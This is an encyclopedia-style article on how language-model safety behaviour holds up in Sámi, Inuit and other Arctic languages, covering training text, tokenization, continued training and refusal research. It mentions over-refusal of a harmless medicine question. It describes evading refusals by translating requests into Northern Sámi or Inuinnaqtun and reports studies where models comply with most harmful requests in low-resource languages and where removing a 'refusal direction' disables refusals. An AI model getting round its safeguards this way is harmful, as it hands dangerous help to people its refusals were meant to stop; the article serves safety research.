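# Safety behavior of language models in Sámi, Inuit and other Arctic indigenous languages

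## The languages and how a chatbot handles them

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text a user types. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model with further training in how to answer people. Its safety behavior is how it responds to requests that could lead to harm. This mainly means whether it declines them, but also includes whether it helps with harmless requests that look alarming and whether its advice is sound enough to act on. Companies build and check this behavior mainly in English and other large languages, but people also write to chatbots in Northern Sámi, Inuktitut, Greenlandic and other indigenous languages of the Arctic. These are all low-resource languages, meaning that models have little digital text to learn from, or little labelled data (text that people have sorted by hand, for example into threats and harmless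 remarks). Researchers have made few direct measurements of safety in these languages. Much of the argument therefore relies on results from other low-resource languages, such as Somali or Hausa, and those results may not fully apply to Arctic languages.

### The languages

The Sámi languages belong to the same family as Finnish and Estonian. Their speakers live in Sápmi, which stretches from central Norway and Sweden through northern Finland to the Kola Peninsula in Russia. Northern Sámi is the largest of the nine languages, according to The Barents Observer's *Google adds North Sámi to translation service*. Speaker numbers are rough because neither Norway nor Sweden counts people by language. Common estimates put Northern Sámi at 20,000 to 25,000 speakers and Lule Sámi at one or two thousand. South, Inari, Skolt and Kildin Sámi have a few hundred speakers each, Pite and Ume Sámi a few dozen,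 and Ter Sámi almost none. Speakers of neighboring Sámi languages can often understand each other, but speakers of South Sámi and Northern Sámi can't, so a chatbot that can handle Northern Sámi doesn't necessarily serve all Sámi speakers.

The nine languages also differ in legal status. Kommunal- og distriktsdepartementet's *Samisk språk, kultur og samfunnsliv* (2026), a white paper from the Norwegian ministry that coordinates Sámi policy, describes how Norway applies the European charter on minority languages. Northern, Lule and South Sámi come under the charter's stricter part, which sets detailed duties for schools, courts and public offices. Lule and South Sámi have had this status only since 2021. Pite, Ume and Skolt Sámi have no protection under the charter in Norway, and the Sámi Parliament wants that to change.

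The Inuit languages, which are unrelated to Sámi, form another chain from Alaska to Greenland. From west to east, the main ones are Iñupiaq, Inuvialuktun, Inuinnaqtun, Inuktitut and Kalaallisut, or Greenlandic. "Inuktut" is a common name for the Inuit varieties in Canada, which have over 39,000 speakers according to Google. One of these, Inuinnaqtun, is the mother tongue of fewer than 600 people, according to MobileSyrup's *Inuinnaqtun added to Microsoft Translator* (2022). Iñupiaq has perhaps one or two thousand speakers, most of them old. By contrast, some 50,000 people speak Kalaallisut, most of Greenland's population, and it has replaced Danish as the official language, as ArcticToday's *Greenlandic language experts hope a new tool will help speed translations* notes.

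The Yupik languages of Alaska and easternmost Russia are related to the Inuit languages. The largest, Central Alaskan Yup'ik, has around 10,000 speakers. Gwich'in, which has a few hundred speakers, belongs to the separate Dene family. The languages of Arctic Russia include Chukchi, Nenets and several smaller ones, as well as Yakut and Komi, which have many more speakers.

| Language | Where | Official status | Script |
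|---|---|---|---|
| Northern, Lule and South Sámi | Norway, Sweden; Northern Sámi also in Finland | Equal standing with Norwegian in designated municipalities; Sámi is a national minority language in Sweden | Latin, with letters such as č, đ and ŋ |
| Inari and Skolt Sámi | Finland; Skolt also in Russia | A right to use them with authorities in Finland, as with Northern Sámi | Latin |
| Kildin Sámi | Kola Peninsula | None | Cyrillic |
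| Iñupiaq | Northern Alaska | Official in Alaska since 2014 | Latin |
| Inuvialuktun, Inuinnaqtun | Western Canadian Arctic | Both official in the Northwest Territories; Inuinnaqtun also in Nunavut | Latin |
| Inuktitut | Nunavut, northern Quebec, Labrador | Official in Nunavut and the Northwest Territories | Syllabics in much of the area, Latin in the rest |
| Kalaallisut | Greenland | Sole official language | Latin |
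| Yupik languages | Alaska, Chukotka | Official in Alaska | Latin; Cyrillic in Russia |
| Gwich'in | Alaska, Yukon, Northwest Territories | Official in Alaska and the Northwest Territories | Latin |
| Chukchi, Nenets | Arctic Russia | Some protection as languages of small indigenous peoples | Cyrillic |

### One word taken apart

The Inuit and Yupik languages are polysynthetic: they build long words from many meaningful parts, so that one word can say what English says in a sentence. When Microsoft (2021) added Inuktitut to its translation program, it published a few useful phrases. One was *Alianaigusukpunga takujunnarakkit!*, for "Pleased to meet you!" The second word has these pieces:

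- *taku-*, "see"
- *-junnaq-*, "be able to"
- *-rakkit*, "because I … you"

Together the pieces mean "because I can see you", and the whole phrase means roughly "I am happy because I can see you". The last piece alone expresses "because", "I" and "you". The *q* of *-junnaq-* is missing from the finished word because sounds change where pieces meet. In syllabics, a script whose characters mostly stand for syllables, the word is ᑕᑯᔪᓐᓇᕋᒃᑭᑦ, which has nine characters where the Latin spelling has fifteen letters.

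In an Inuit language, a speaker can replace a word's ending with one that means "because you … me", or add a piece that means "not", and produce an ordinary word that has never appeared on a web page. Such words are difficult for a program that learns from examples. The Sámi languages pack less into a single word, but they inflect heavily and change the inside of words as well as the end. In Northern Sámi, for example, *guolli* is "fish" and *guoli* is "of the fish".

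### The path of a message

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot, in Inuktitut, how much fever medicine a small child may take.

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the message into tokens, the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that a language model reads and writes as single units. Developers fix the list of possible tokens in advance, often 100,000 or more, by merging letters that often occur side by side in a large sample of text. A common English word gets its own token, but *takujunnarakkit* almost certainly does not. It might be split into *tak-uj-unn-ar-akk-it*, where the cuts don't match the boundaries between the parts that mean "see", "be able to" and "because". In syllabics, it is likely to take even more tokens.

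The model then computes, for every token on the list, how probable it is that this token comes next. It picks a likely one, adds it to the text and computes again, until the answer is complete. For a message *x* and an answer *y* of *n* tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A language model uses the same formula to calculate token probabilities in every language, but the amount of training text varies by language. A model trained on very few Inuktitut sentences about medicine still assigns a probability to every token, so it produces an answer, which may be good, garbled or in English.

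A refusal such as "I can't help with that" is also a string of tokens, and developers change how likely it is through safety training. This comes after the initial training on text and teaches a model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Developers show the model sample requests with suitable answers, or reward the answers that raters prefer, until a refusal becomes likely after a request for a nerve agent and unlikely after a question about fever medicine. They cannot repeat this for thousands of languages, so they rely on cross-lingual transfer, in which what a model learns in one language carries over to another. If the model processes a request in Inuktitut much as it would the same request in English, the safety training should work in Inuktitut too.

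*Omnilingual MT* (2026), a paper from Meta on translation for 1,600 languages, reports that models can partly understand many poorly supported languages that they cannot write reliably. The claim is about such languages in general, and the Arctic ones may differ. If it holds for Inuktitut, a chatbot could understand a request well enough to act on it but write its refusal or advice in bad Inuktitut.

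Many services put a toxicity filter around the model, a separate program that checks the user's message, the model's answer or both for hateful, threatening or otherwise harmful text. It typically scores the text for each kind of harm and blocks or flags it when a score passes a set limit. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, runs filters of this sort, and even questions from a general knowledge test sometimes trigger them. The test scores in Anthropic's *Multilingual support* leave out questions that safety classifiers blocked or that went unanswered, at most 1.7 percent for any one score. A filter has usually been trained on different text from the chatbot, so it can fail in Inuktitut even where the chatbot reads the language tolerably, or the other way round.

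A filter may therefore block the parent's question, the model may refuse to answer out of misplaced caution, or it may give the wrong dose.

### Which services claim to support these languages

The makers of translation services make the most definite claims. In June 2024 Google added 110 languages to Google Translate (Caswell, 2024, *110 new languages are coming to Google Translate*). They included Northern Sámi, Chukchi, Yakut and Komi, according to The Barents Observer, and Kalaallisut, according to Smartprix's *Google Translate Adds Support for 110 languages*. Google can add this many because it no longer needs a stock of translated sentences for each language. Caswell explains that for an earlier batch, in 2022, it used a method in which a model learns to translate into a language without being given an example. Google later added Inuktut, in syllabics and in Latin letters, after taking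 advice from Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami, the national organization of Inuit in Canada. Google warned at the launch that the tool "will still make many mistakes".

Microsoft Translator has offered Inuktitut since 2021. It added Inuinnaqtun and Inuktitut in Latin letters a year later, according to Microsoft's *Introducing Inuinnaqtun and Romanized Inuktitut!* (2022). Being on the list of supported languages doesn't prove that a language has much text or many users, since the table in Microsoft's *Translator language support* also includes Klingon in two scripts. Microsoft's *Giving every language a voice* (2026) describes more recent work with the Government of Nunavut to adapt open-weight language models (models that anyone can download and modify) to Inuktitut.

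OpenAI's *How to change your language setting in ChatGPT* lists 59 supported languages, including Danish, Norwegian, Swedish, Finnish and Russian, but no Sámi or Inuit language. The list covers only menus and buttons, so users can still type in Inuktitut. Claude's menus come in fewer languages, none of them from the Arctic, but Anthropic's *How to use Claude in your preferred language* tells users that they can chat "in any language". Anthropic also claims "meaningful capabilities" in languages with fewer digital resources. Its *Multilingual support* page gives scores for 15 languages. The weakest is Yoruba, where the strongest Claude model in the table reaches 98.5 percent of its English result and the smallest 87.0 percent. These results are impressive for Yoruba, but it has tens of millions of speakers, so very little can be inferred from them about Inari Sámi. The scores also measure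 exam knowledge, not refusals.

User reports are mixed. Baker (2026), in *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say*, quotes Ali Mehdi of Heritage Lab, a company in northern Quebec with its own translation tool, who says that ChatGPT answers questions in Inuktitut with "gibberish". For Greenlandic, Polar Journal published the assessment that models like ChatGPT had suddenly, within months, begun to produce high-quality translations. Both could be right, since they concern different languages and different tasks, but neither is a measurement. The Sámi AI Lab, a research group at the Sámi University of Applied Sciences and UiT The Arctic University of Norway, finds that models are beginning to support Northern Sámi but that the tests needed to check their output are largely missing. The group is building one such test.

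There are also local tools, including Ábo, the Sámi AI Lab's system for transcribing and translating spoken Sámi, and the commercial AI translator that MediaCatch presents in *New Greenlandic-Danish Translation Tool Revolutionizes Communication Between Denmark and Greenland*. Greenland's Language Secretariat (Oqaasileriffik) chose a different approach in 2005. Its programs use grammar rules that linguists write by hand, and its *Language technology* explains this choice by the structure of the language and the severe shortage of training data. A rule-based translator can produce a bad sentence, but it does not give advice, so there is seldom a need to decide what it should refuse.

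### Why failures matter

A wrong answer can do the most direct damage in health care. Some Nunavut residents speak only an Inuit language and travel far to see a doctor, and Microsoft's *Government of Nunavut preserving endangered Inuit languages and culture* (2022) presents the company's translator as a help to them. Nunatsiaq News' *'My name is Taqqiq, I can read text'* shows a user turning an English fact sheet on tuberculosis into spoken Inuktitut. The Sámi AI Lab is developing tools with which clinicians who know no Sámi could give Sámi patients cognitive tests, but these clinicians could not tell if the software asked the wrong question.

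Public offices without an interpreter may well turn to chatbots too. Since 2022, Norwegian law has required public offices to use a qualified interpreter when legal protection or proper care demands it, and has forbidden them to use children as interpreters. A temporary exemption from the qualification requirement ends on December 31, 2026, and the Sámi Parliament says, in its comments in the white paper by Kommunal- og distriktsdepartementet, that interpreter training falls short of the need. Carl (2026) reports in *Samer har ret til at tale deres modersmål* that Norwegian police question Sámi in Norwegian despite their right to their own language, and that Greenland has the same problem.

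In Nunavut, teachers now add comments in Inuktitut to report cards for parents who read only that language, according to Microsoft, and developers hope that chatbots will help children learn it. Younger Inuit were less likely to speak Inuktitut very well in 2022 than in 2017, according to the Statistics Canada survey that Baker cites, so the young people a chatbot could help most are the least able to catch its errors. Developers learn of a chatbot's mistakes in English from a steady stream of complaints, but Inuinnaqtun has fewer than 600 native speakers who could report mistakes in that language. *Safe Mode* (2026), an article in the northern Canadian magazine Up Here, adds that a single mistranslation matters more when a language has little text. It also describes a difference between languages that could cause errors no spelling check would find. Dana Tizya-Tramm, a former chief of the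 Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation, says that Gwich'in has no words for north, south, east and west, and that speakers give directions by the flow of the rivers.

A chatbot that writes excellent Greenlandic but fails to recognize harmful requests in it is more dangerous than one that writes gibberish. In 2019 somebody forged a letter from Greenland's foreign minister to an American senator, asking for money for an independence referendum. Few foreigners could have written to Greenlanders in Greenlandic at the time, but Polar Journal argues that new translation tools have made the population easier to reach and so easier to deceive.

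People who don't speak these languages can also use them to try to get around a chatbot's refusal. Someone turned down in English can paste the request into a translator, submit the Northern Sámi or Inuinnaqtun version, and translate the reply back. Microsoft linked Inuinnaqtun to more than 100 other languages on the day it was added, so its few hundred native speakers are a small part of those who can now send a message in it. The method works only if the translation keeps the request intact and the safeguards miss it. Poor translation has provided some protection, but that protection weakens as translation improves, and speakers of these languages have reason to want it to improve.

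## The text that models learn from

A chatbot can learn Inuktitut or Northern Sámi only from text that its developers found and kept. Little text exists in these languages, and much of it comes from legislatures, public offices and churches. Automatic processing then loses or damages some of it. The most reliable counts of available text are for Inuktitut and the Sámi languages, so any conclusions drawn from them about Greenlandic or Yup'ik are inferences.

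### How much text there is

Nunavut's legislature publishes its debates in English and Inuktitut. *The Nunavut Hansard Inuktitut–English Parallel Corpus 3.0 with Preliminary Machine Translation Results* (Joanis, Knowles and colleagues, 2020) presents a parallel corpus, in which the two versions are matched sentence by sentence. Translation software is usually built from this kind of text. The corpus covers 687 days of debate from April 1999 to June 2017 and holds 8,068,977 Inuktitut words and 17,330,271 English words. Both versions record the same speeches, but one polysynthetic Inuktitut word corresponds to about two English words here, so a plain word count makes the amount of Inuktitut text look like half of what it is.

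With about 1.3 million sentence pairs, the corpus was the largest of its kind for any polysynthetic language. Joanis and colleagues write that it moves Inuktitut away from low-resource status, but only for translation and only for legislative debate. Legislators discuss hospital budgets but rarely, for example, how much fever medicine to give a toddler. Much of the Inuktitut is also translated or interpreted live from English. Two Inuktitut experts matched six days of debate by hand and marked 41 percent of the passages where they had disagreed as containing incomplete or incorrect translations. The rate for the whole corpus is probably lower, since these were the difficult passages. The free corpus also stops in 2017, and the latest release listed on the *Nunavut Hansard* page of OPUS, a public collection of translated text, is a minor revision, so the vocabulary of the Covid pandemic is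 missing.

For Sámi, the main collections come from Giellatekno and Divvun, two research groups at UiT The Arctic University of Norway. Their *SIKOR North Saami free corpus* has 8,936,437 tokens, counting words and punctuation marks rather than the pieces of text a language model processes. It contains administrative, legal, religious and scientific texts as well as fiction and non-fiction. Their *SIKOR South Saami free corpus* has 646,273 tokens, and their *SIKOR Lule Saami free corpus* has 535,367.

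Libraries hold much more text on paper. The National Library of Norway has scanned about 650,000 books and 4.6 million newspaper issues. It classes about 3,000 of the books and 4,500 of the issues as Sámi, according to *Comparative analysis of optical character recognition methods for Sámi texts* (Enstad, Trosterud and colleagues, 2025). Scanning produces a picture, and a program must recognize the letters in it. In a test on 848 lines in four Sámi languages, the library's existing transcriptions had 18.7 percent of the words wrong. Letters that Norwegian lacks caused the most trouble, and the most common error was reading *á* as *å*. A model that trains on such text learns misspelled words. Enstad and colleagues retrained three recognition programs and cut the error rate to between 3.0 and 4.7 percent. They had only 58 hand-transcribed Sámi pages for training, which they supplemented with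 machine transcriptions and artificial images of printed lines.

In August 2026 the library's AI lab, NbAiLab, published a detailed count of the text used to train a new model, *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview*. The model's public description lists 42.2 million words of Northern Sámi and 24.3 billion of Bokmål, the more common of the two written forms of Norwegian. The developers repeated text in the smaller languages to give the model more training on them.

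| Language | Words collected | Words after repetition | Bokmål words collected per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian (Bokmål) | 24.3 billion | 24.3 billion | 1 |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 1.1 billion | 11.1 billion | 22 |
| Northern Sámi | 42.2 million | 136.6 million | 577 |
| Inari Sámi | 2.6 million | 26.1 million | 9,300 |
| South Sámi | 2.5 million | 25.1 million | 9,700 |
| Lule Sámi | 1.9 million | 19.4 million | 12,500 |
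| Skolt Sámi | 1.2 million | 11.7 million | 20,700 |
| Ume Sámi | 4,290 | 42,900 | 5.7 million |

Someone reading eight hours a day could finish the Northern Sámi text in about a year, and the Ume Sámi text in under half an hour. *Small Languages, Big Models* (Samuel, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) estimates that there is about a thousand times as much English text as Norwegian, which works out to very roughly 600,000 English words for each word of Northern Sámi.

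About two fifths of the Northern Sámi words in NbAiLab's count come from a general web collection, and a quarter come from the UiT groups. Scanned books supply 2.2 million words, roughly the length of a few dozen ordinary books, so most of the library's Sámi books are apparently not yet included.

### From web page to training text

Most training text for large models comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organization that regularly copies a large part of the web. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a dataset that draws on 96 of these copies and covers 1,868 language-script pairs. Developers of such datasets typically use one program to strip menus and advertisements from each page, another to guess its language, and others to remove duplicates and pages that look like junk. Some developers also drop pages that contain words on a blocklist.

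Even a very accurate language identification program does badly on a rare language. Suppose a web crawl holds a billion pages, of which 1,000 are in Northern Sámi. The program recognizes 99 percent of these, or 990 pages, and mistakes only one in 100,000 of the other pages for Northern Sámi. That still adds about 10,000 wrong pages, so only about 9 percent of the pages labeled Northern Sámi are actually in that language.

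These figures are invented, but NbAiLab's count shows signs of the same problem. It includes 12,292 words of Northern Sámi from a collection of mathematical web pages that are nearly all in English, and 424 from a collection of computer code. Most of these are probably mislabeled formulas or fragments. The count also includes 13 million words of Old Norse, five times as many as for Inari Sámi, although nobody has spoken Old Norse for centuries. Some of that text is presumably Icelandic or Faroese.

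Missed pages are a bigger loss. NbAiLab took text from two large web collections, FineWeb2 and the European HPLT 3.0. FineWeb2 supplied 1.3 times as much Bokmål as HPLT and about twice as much Faroese, but 103 times as much Northern Sámi (16.3 million words against 158,000). Differences in what was on the web can't explain a gap that large. Removing duplicates might explain part of it, but that should have affected Faroese too. More likely, one project's software failed to recognize Northern Sámi or had no category for it, so the pages were labeled as another language or discarded.

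Old Inuktitut files can also disappear because of their fonts. Before computers had standard codes for syllabics, people typed ordinary letters and digits in special fonts that displayed them as syllabic characters. If a program ignores the font, the name of the Legislative Assembly of Nunavut comes out as "kNK5 moZos3=x". Joanis and colleagues could convert the Assembly's early debates because the Word files recorded which font each passage used. Plain web text doesn't include the font, so a program that sorts it would probably discard the page.

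A language guesser also can't tell whether a person or a translation program wrote a page, and machine-written pages do return as training text.

*Small Languages, Big Models*, from the University of Oslo, crawled the web specifically for Northern Sámi and gathered about 13 million words. The crawler started from the external links on the Sámi Wikipedia and followed links from page to page as long as GlotLID, a language identification tool, recognized Northern Sámi and the site allowed crawling. It would have missed any page linked only from Norwegian pages. NbAiLab later used this crawl but counts only 5.7 million words from it, perhaps because much of the rest duplicated text it already had.

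Quality filters select pages using simple statistics, many of which developers worked out on English text. A widely copied rule from Gopher, a language model that DeepMind presented in 2021, discards a page if its words average fewer than three or more than ten characters. Joanis and colleagues give a sentence from the Nunavut debates that they consider typical. Its eight words average 14 characters in Latin letters and nine in syllabics, so a page of such sentences would fail the test in Latin letters but pass in syllabics.

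*FineWeb2* adapts its filters to each language, which should help, but it tests its design choices on only 14 languages, partly because many small languages have too little text. It also reports that many of its small-language collections consist almost entirely of text from or related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model that learned a language from such text may lack vocabulary that matters for safety, such as the word for an overdose.

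Blocklists can remove the pages from which a model would learn about sensitive subjects. For C4, an early and influential web corpus, Google dropped every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene terms. This removes pornography, but it can also remove a clinic's page on sexual health or an abuse victim's account. Unlike English, which has plenty of other pages on these subjects, South Sámi may have none.

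A list of offensive words in one language can also flag harmless words in another. *Slut* is Swedish and Danish for "end", and *sex* is Swedish for "six". If developers apply an English list to a Sámi page with a few lines of Swedish on it, they may throw out the whole page. A list of Inuktitut words would instead miss much offensive text, because a word can take so many endings that most of its forms would not be on the list. Developers seldom publish what their filters removed, so it is hard to estimate how much text in Arctic languages is lost.

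### Characters, bytes and tokens

The remaining text then goes through the tokenizer. Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the usual standard, a plain Latin letter takes one byte, a Sámi letter such as *č* or *ŋ* takes two, and a syllabic character takes three. The nine letters of "Inuktitut" therefore take 9 bytes, while the six characters of the same word in syllabics, ᐃᓄᒃᑎᑐᑦ, take 18. The first character, ᐃ, is stored as 225, 144, 131.

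Many tokenizers have a token for each of the 256 possible bytes and fall back on these when nothing longer fits. This lets them represent any text, but some text takes many tokens. If the tokenizer's list of tokens contains no syllabics, ᐃᓄᒃᑎᑐᑦ becomes 18 tokens. If the list has a token for every syllabic character, the word becomes six tokens. It becomes a single token only if it was common in the sample from which the developers made the list. In Latin letters, the word (Inuktitut) needs at most nine tokens and usually fewer.

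A typical sentence from the Nunavut debates takes 225 bytes in syllabics, 122 in Latin letters and 103 in its English version. Most of the 14 English words are common enough to be single tokens, so the English might need 15 or 20 tokens. In the worst case, the syllabics would need 225, one for each byte. An answer limited to 1,000 tokens would then have room for about four such sentences in syllabics and more than 50 in English. A medical warning at the end of a long answer could be cut off. Services that charge by the token cost more in syllabics, and answers take longer. A model that writes byte by byte can also put bytes in an invalid order, which produces a broken character.

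Samuel and colleagues measured tokens per word in Northern Sámi and Bokmål, using the tokenizer of Mistral-Nemo, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and one they had made for Norwegian and Sámi. Mistral's tokenizer needed 1.79 tokens per word for Bokmål and 2.63 for Northern Sámi. The new one needed 1.22 and 1.82, about 30 percent fewer for each language, even though its token list was less than half as long. Northern Sámi still takes about one and a half times as many tokens per word as Bokmål. Some of that gap must come from the language's many word forms, and some from the shortage of Sámi text in the sample. For Inuktitut, the byte count gives only an upper limit on the number of tokens, and the actual number depends on each company's token list.

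### Training an existing model further

Forty million words are far too few to train a capable chatbot from scratch. Samuel and colleagues calculate, using a common rule for matching model size to the amount of text, that even 24 billion words would suit a model of only about one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Researchers therefore use continued training, which means training an existing model further on new text. They rely on cross-lingual transfer, in which abilities learned in one language carry over to another, to supply what the new text can't teach.

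Paul, Buckchash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a More Inclusive AI*, made an early attempt with Northern Sámi. They assembled about 22 million tokens from public sources, more than half of it administrative text and news, and trained models of up to about seven billion parameters. For some other small languages, researchers had asked ChatGPT to write extra training text, but in 2024 its Northern Sámi was too poor for that. The main comparison was between a model that started from Finnish, a related language, and one that started from random numbers. The measure was cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better:

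loss = −(1/n) × [log P(y₁) + log P(y₂ | y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

The model that started from Finnish reached a loss of 4.27, the one trained on Finnish, Norwegian and Northern Sámi together reached 4.80, and the one trained from scratch reached 6.73. Some of the paper's other scores don't fit these losses, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact values.

A good score does not guarantee that a model can write usable text. A model of a different type, first trained on English, reached an almost perfect loss of 0.00015, but it produced a row of dots when the researchers gave it a sentence to continue. Even the best model drifted off topic, following a sentence about dogs chasing balls in a park with a remark about fish. Paul and colleagues did not test safety, and there was little to test, since none of the models could hold a conversation.

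The Oslo group got much further with NorMistral-11B, an open-weight model for Norwegian and Northern Sámi. They started from Mistral-Nemo and replaced its tokenizer with their own. The numbers that represent each token in the model then no longer matched the new token list, so the model could not process text properly. To fix this, they adjusted only those numbers for 1,000 training steps. Without this step, large random errors would have spread through the model and destroyed what it had already learned. They then trained the whole model on 250 billion tokens. Northern Sámi made up only 0.5 percent of these, or about 40 million words repeated 16 times, the maximum the researchers allowed.

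NorMistral scored 50.4 BLEU when translating short sentences from English into Northern Sámi. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many word sequences match a human translation. Mistral-Nemo scored 6.5 before the extra training, and the best of the other models scored 28.5. This is a large gain from so little text, but the model also got worse at some tasks. Its score fell from 62.8 to 56.7 on a reading test in Bokmål and from 86.9 to 77.9 on a set of general knowledge questions. The original model may have seen some of these questions in training, which would have inflated its score. Still, the drop is a reason to check what else continued training has changed, including refusals.

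No such check is available for Sámi. Samuel and colleagues tested the language only through translation, which they call "obviously insufficient". They also used a base version of Mistral-Nemo, which has no safety training. There were therefore no learned refusals to preserve, and anyone who builds a Sámi chatbot on NorMistral has to add them.

In May, the National Library of Norway (2026) released Borealis, a family of models in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The library started from Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, which could already chat and refuse requests, and trained them further on sample instructions and answers for Norwegian and English assistants. These included a small set from newspapers under a licence deal. The library found that NorMistral remains very strong on some Sámi and translation tasks.

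The library also added its own safety step, "prompt baking". A system prompt is a standing instruction that a chatbot receives before the user's message, for example to decline dangerous requests. The aim of baking is to make the model behave as if the prompt were there when it isn't. NbAiLab's *borealis-4b*, the description of one of the models, explains how. For a system prompt *s* and a message *x*, the developers train a small set of additional parameters, the adapter, to make this quantity as small as possible:

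D( P(y | s, x), P_adapter(y | x) )

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The developers then add the adapter to the model at a quarter strength, because higher strengths did more harm to the model's other abilities. Even so, the National Library of Norway reports that the safer versions usually perform slightly worse than the others.

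The library reports that the two largest models did especially well in red-teaming, where testers try to provoke harmful answers. The research institute Simula has also tested Borealis for safety. But NbAiLab states that performance outside Norwegian and English "has not been fully characterized". Prompt baking trains the model to behave as it does under the system prompt. If the prompt had little effect on the model's answers to requests in Northern Sámi, baking it in would not make those answers safer.

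When the library presented new Borealis models in August 2026, Sigma2, which runs Norway's national supercomputers, wrote in *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026) that the family included models for Sámi. A preview of Borealis 2 followed on August 21. Its developers took a chat version of Gemma 4, continued its training on the mix in the table above, and then trained it on sample instructions. Such further training can weaken refusals a model has already learned. NbAiLab warns that the preview "has not been completely safety-aligned" and may follow harmful instructions. The training mix contained 137 million words of Northern Sámi, counting repeats, but the developers name only Norwegian and English as languages for early evaluation.

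## Why refusals weaken in languages rarely seen in training

No published test appears to measure how often a chatbot refuses harmful requests in a Sámi or Inuit language. The Sámi AI Lab is preparing a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) for Sámi, but describes it as a test of language and cultural nuance and does not mention refusals. The geographically closest test is Simula's *Safety evaluation of language models for Norwegian deployment*, which compares five models, including one of the Borealis models and OpenAI's GPT-5, on 36 Norwegian scenarios. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 papers selected from about 1,500, but the individual languages in its search terms are all African, so it could have missed a paper on Sámi. Welo Data's *Global Security Blind Spots* describes a company's test of harmful requests in 79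 languages. Its public summary doesn't name the languages, so an Arctic language could be among them.

The closest evidence comes from tests in African languages such as Somali, Yoruba and Hausa, and in Bashkir, a minority language of Russia. These tests can show whether refusals learned in English carry over to languages with little text, and what a model does when they don't. They can't be used to work out a refusal rate for Inuktitut, because none of the tested languages is polysynthetic, as Inuktitut is, and Somali alone has 15 to 20 million speakers, at least 300 times as many as Greenlandic.

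### The refusal signal

Most examples of harmful requests in safety training are in English, yet models also refuse in German or Russian. They must therefore react to something more general than English words. As a model reads a request, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) traced refusals to one pattern in these numbers. To find it, researchers give a model many harmful and many harmless requests, average the activations for each group, and subtract:

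r = (average activations on harmful requests) − (average activations on harmless requests)

The result, *r*, is the refusal direction. Adding it to a model's activations made the model refuse even harmless instructions, and removing it largely eliminated refusals. This shows that the direction helps cause refusals. A request for a poison recipe normally produces activations that lie far along *r*, and the model begins its answer with something like "I'm sorry". A question about fever medicine doesn't, so the model answers it.

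A harmful request in Inuktitut can trigger the same refusal as its English version only if the two produce similar activations in the model. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) examined this with requests machine-translated from English into 13 other languages. A refusal direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai controlled refusals in the other languages about as well as the English one did. Models therefore don't seem to learn a separate way of refusing in each language.

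Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, complied with 1.9 percent of 572 harmful requests in English, 3.8 percent in Russian and 82.9 percent in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues traced the failures to a step before refusal, where the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Outside English, the activations for the two kinds of request often lay close together, so a harmful request produced too weak a signal to trigger a refusal. The amount of training text can't be the only reason, since the same model complied with 29.2 percent of the requests in Korean, which has plenty of text, and only 9.1 percent in Polish.

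Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, which has about 1.1 million native speakers. Ivanova tested Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and measured how well it separated harmful from harmless requests using the silhouette score. For each request, let *a* be its average distance to the other requests in its own group and *b* its average distance to those in the other group. Then

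s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average of *s* over all requests is close to 1 when the two groups lie far apart and close to 0 when they overlap.

| Language | Harmful requests not refused (%) | Separation of harmful from harmless |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5 | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 0.065 |

The model refused less in languages where it separated the two kinds of request less, apart from a small reversal between Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova then added the English refusal direction to the activations. This stronger signal reduced non-refusals from 24 to 1 percent in Belarusian, but only from 88 to 41 percent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 percent in Tajik. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* describes a similar failure in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa, where the model has a refusal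 mechanism that does not activate. It proposes holding the English signal in place while the model answers.

Ivanova counts every answer that is not a refusal as compliance. Some of those answers may have been useless, so the model may have given harmful help in fewer than 92 percent of the Tajik cases.

Belarusian closely resembles Russian, and the model may have treated it partly as Russian. Northern Sámi might get some similar help from Finnish, but those two languages are much further apart. Tajik did worst of the languages compared, even though it is largely mutually intelligible with Farsi. The resemblance may not have helped the model because Tajik is written in Cyrillic letters and Farsi in Arabic ones. If a difference in script can have this effect, a model might refuse less often when Inuktitut is written in syllabics than when it is written in Latin letters. Software can convert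 most Inuktitut text between the two scripts, so this would be easy to test, but there is no sign that anyone has done so.

### How much of the signal gets through

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured the signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They used models of seven to eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer. For each language *L* they computed the difference between harmful and harmless requests, *r_L*, and asked how much of the English refusal direction it contained:

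retained share = (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en) × 100

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the products. The retained share is 100 percent if the difference in Hausa is identical to the difference in English, about 0 if the two are unrelated, and negative if they point in opposite directions.

The main results cover twelve combinations of three models (Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5) and the four languages. For directly translated requests, the retained share was below 10 percent in eleven combinations, six of which were negative. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at 27 percent. Even there, the difference between harmful and harmless requests was about 59 percent as large as in English and pointed only partly in the same direction.

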